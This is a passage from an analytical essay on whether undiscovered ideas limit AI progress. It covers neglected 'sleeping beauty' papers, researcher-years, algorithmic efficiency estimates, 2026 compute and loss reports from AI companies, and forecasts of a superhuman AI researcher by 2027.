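A fair sample would also include the ideas that nobody has found. Suppose a field started 70 years ago with 300 useful ideas to discover, all usable from the beginning, and the amount of research stayed constant.

| Average wait for each idea | Ideas at the start | Found within 70 years | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30 years | 100 | 90 | 10 |
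| 300 years | 100 | 21 | 79 |

The hardest group accounts for a tenth of the known ideas but almost nine-tenths of the missing ones. Even a complete history of the field would therefore make the missing ideas look easier than they are. But if some ideas become usable only when computers improve, the missing ones would also include easy ideas that nobody has had a reason to look for yet.

### Papers that nobody noticed

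Some missing ideas may already be in print, as ReLU was from 1969. *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) measured how often papers are overlooked for years before suddenly becoming popular, using the citation records of 22 million papers from the natural and social sciences over more than a century.

Earlier studies had relied on arbitrary cut-offs, such as a minimum of 250 citations. Ke and colleagues instead gave every paper a score. They drew a straight line from the paper's citation count in its first year to its count in the year it was cited most. For each year up to that year, they subtracted the real count from the line's value and divided the difference by the real count (or by 1 if there were no citations). The score was the sum of the results.

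A paper whose citations rise steadily scores 0. A paper with no citations until it peaks at 20 citations at age ten scores 90, and if the same peak comes at age 50, it scores 490. Early citations lower the score sharply, so a paper with five citations in every year before the same peak at age ten scores only 13.5.

No natural boundary in the scores separated neglected papers from ordinary ones. Most papers scored low, and the number of papers fell smoothly as scores rose to very high values. Among about 385,000 physics papers, one from 1951 scored 1,722. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations at random, keeping them in time order, the highest score was 30. Many of the top papers became influential more than 50 years after publication, and a 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson took over a century.

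Ke and colleagues conclude that long neglect is "not exceptional", whereas *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition more or less rare and says that many well-cited papers get most of their credit within three to five years. Both can be right, since any particular good paper will probably be noticed quickly, but even a small share of millions of papers adds up to many neglected ones. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports an earlier finding that an almost uncited paper's chance of ever becoming popular falls rapidly as the years pass.

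Citations can't show why a paper went unnoticed. The 1951 physics paper, by Clarence Zener, is about magnetism in certain manganese compounds. Its citations rose sharply in 1994, around the time physicists found that a magnetic field can enormously change the electrical resistance of such compounds. So physicists may have known about the paper earlier but had no use for it. Ke and colleagues also found that the most delayed physics papers fall into a few topics, and that papers on the same topic have very similar citation histories. We would expect this if a new discovery or tool made a whole topic useful at once.

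The most delayed papers often became important outside the discipline in which they appeared, much as backpropagation did. A search for missing AI ideas could therefore include old papers from other fields. But the study covers only papers with at least one citation, so it leaves out any good ideas that nobody ever cited.

### From calendar years to researcher-years

All these delays, including the ones behind Yudkowsky and Soares's warning, are measured in calendar years, but the field now does far more research in a decade than it used to. Suppose 50 researchers looked for an idea for 40 years before one of them found it. That is 2,000 researcher-years of work, which a field of 100,000 people does in about a week.

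If this calculation were realistic, almost no ideas of that difficulty could still be missing. The large field would do 50 times the necessary work every year, so the chance of overlooking such an idea for even one year would be negligible.

But most of the 100,000 people work on something else. If one in a hundred works on the right problem, the search takes two years instead of a week. Those thousand people also read the same papers and try similar things. If the effective amount of searching grows only with the square root of the number of people, a field 2,000 times as large searches about 45 times as fast, and would take 11 months instead of the original 40 years. Nobody knows the right exponent for AI research, and it may differ between problems. AI systems doing research could also duplicate each other's work, since nearly all the language models in Prime Intellect's speed contest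 found the same winning ideas.

Researchers also have to share computers. Suppose each of the original 50 ran 20 experiments a year, for a total of 40,000 over 40 years. If today's version of the problem requires such large experiments that the whole field has enough computing power to run only 10,000 a year, then running 40,000 takes four years, however many people are available to plan them.

Finally, the remaining ideas may be harder to find. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) examined industries and products including computer chips, crops and medicines. In almost all of them, research productivity had fallen steeply, and growth had continued because the number of researchers kept rising. The imaginary field with 300 ideas shows one way productivity can fall. With constant effort, researchers find about 128 ideas in the first decade and five in the eighth, because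 they find most of the easy ones early.

AI may be partly protected from this decline, because more powerful computers keep making new techniques worth trying. Residual connections, for example, were of little use until people could train very deep networks. But we can't use a rule drawn from many industries to predict how many easy ideas the next generation of computers will make available.

### Forecasts from different explanations

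If past delays happened because the ideas were hard to find, it is almost impossible to predict when someone will find the next important one. Suppose the average wait is five years at the current level of effort. There is a 10 percent chance that someone finds the idea within about six months, and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than eleven and a half years. After five years without success, the expected wait would still be five years.

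Forecasts can be much narrower when the missing piece is a resource rather than an idea. Suppose a known technique becomes useful once laboratories have 30 times as much compute as today. If their compute triples every year, that takes about three years. It takes 3.7 years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and 2.5 years if it quadruples. The main uncertainty is then whether anyone has estimated the threshold correctly.

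If an idea is being neglected, when it catches on depends on people's opinions. One convincing result could change those opinions within months, as AlexNet did, but somebody may first have to reread an old paper and spend a few weeks testing it.

### What AI companies report about algorithms and compute

In late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements that bear on this question. Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a language model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both papers were mainly about agreeing on limits for AI development.

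Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records. Kaplan's figures also show how much models can improve after pretraining, the first stage of training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from feedback on its answers.

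This looks like evidence that ideas matter more than compute, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true if new methods take little compute to use but a lot to find. Kaplan's account fits a future in which useful methods keep appearing as long as researchers have enough compute to test them. If progress came to depend on a step that is hard to design, more testing might not help for years.

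Outsiders also can't easily tell how many ideas were involved. Taiwan's 自由時報 (Liberty Times), in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), notes that Anthropic hasn't published which new algorithms each Claude model uses or how much each one contributed. A hundred small improvements would be a good reason to expect further steady progress, and a much stronger reason than one large improvement.

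Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with help from AI. Any of the three explanations would allow for a burst, since effort, compute and publicity are all growing. There may already be signs of one. Radar Digital cites an estimate by METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But progress in measured capabilities has not sped up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

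### Six times a year

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the pace of algorithmic progress from test results. Any single test soon becomes too easy, so they combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each trained by one recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

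The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because *k* is. The three families give yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20, and the full range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, although some gains depend on scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues acknowledge this and say they didn't have enough data to test the assumption.

Extending the factor of six into the future assumes that researchers will keep finding new ideas at about the same overall rate. This is a reasonable forecast if many different ideas could produce the same progress, because it doesn't depend on any particular one. It works badly when a single idea matters a great deal. For example, a forecast made in September 2024 by extending the trend would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because of reasoning models, which work through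 a problem step by step before answering.

The same data suggest that the rate of progress roughly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units of capability a year. This evidence is weak, because the method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that contained none. The apparent change also came a few months before the first reasoning models, so those models can't easily explain all of it.

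### A forecast of 2027

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much bolder prediction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

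Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speedup by November was below 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

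Most of their simpler methods extend a recent trend, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. The results range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Extending a trend makes no allowance for an idea that nobody has had yet, so these methods implicitly assume either that current techniques are enough or that new ones will arrive on time.

The group's main model makes a similar assumption in a different way. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it sets a level of effective compute at which AI could replace a company's programmers. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so ten times as many chips count the same as algorithms ten times as efficient. In a model like this, the only effect of a missing idea is that more compute is needed. If a goal depended on a true hard step, no amount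 of compute would be enough until someone had the idea.

Even one missing idea could lower the forecast considerably. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of success by the end of 2027 if nothing is missing, and a 30 percent chance that success also requires one more idea, which would take five years to find on average. Researchers would have about an 18 percent chance of finding that idea within a year, so the overall chance of success would fall to 60 percent. If AI made the search 1.7 times as fast, the overall chance would rise only to 63 percent. AI may speed up the search by less than that, because the models tested in the last section were much better at combining known methods than at inventing new ones.

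The evidence for the acceleration is hard to check. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence could be read in several ways.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's models may instead have begun to improve faster because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI's had about a year earlier. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no similar change until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's acceleration, since they weren't yet good enough.

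If so, part of the acceleration that METR measured came from one important idea, and anyone extending the trend would be assuming that another will follow soon. The delay between the companies would also show that a well-funded laboratory can take a year to get results from an idea even after a competitor has shown that it works.

### Can AI outrun diminishing returns?

Forecasts of very rapid progress also depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes this with *r*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. For example, *r* is 2 if doubling research inputs quadruples efficiency, and one half if doubling efficiency takes four times the inputs.

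If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, more efficient algorithms let the same chips do more research, which leads to still better algorithms. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Scale-dependent gains can make *r* look too high, because past algorithms benefited from growing amounts of compute. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem 3.3 times as efficient. But a test at 10²⁵ FLOP might show that they are only 2.5 times as efficient.

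Davidson considers this a small correction, since companies probably compare their algorithms every few months. It could still matter in a close case. In Davidson's example, efficiency grows about a quarter more slowly, which would lower an estimated *r* of 1.2 to about 0.9. To settle the question, Davidson wants companies to publish how well their new algorithms perform with the previous generation's compute.
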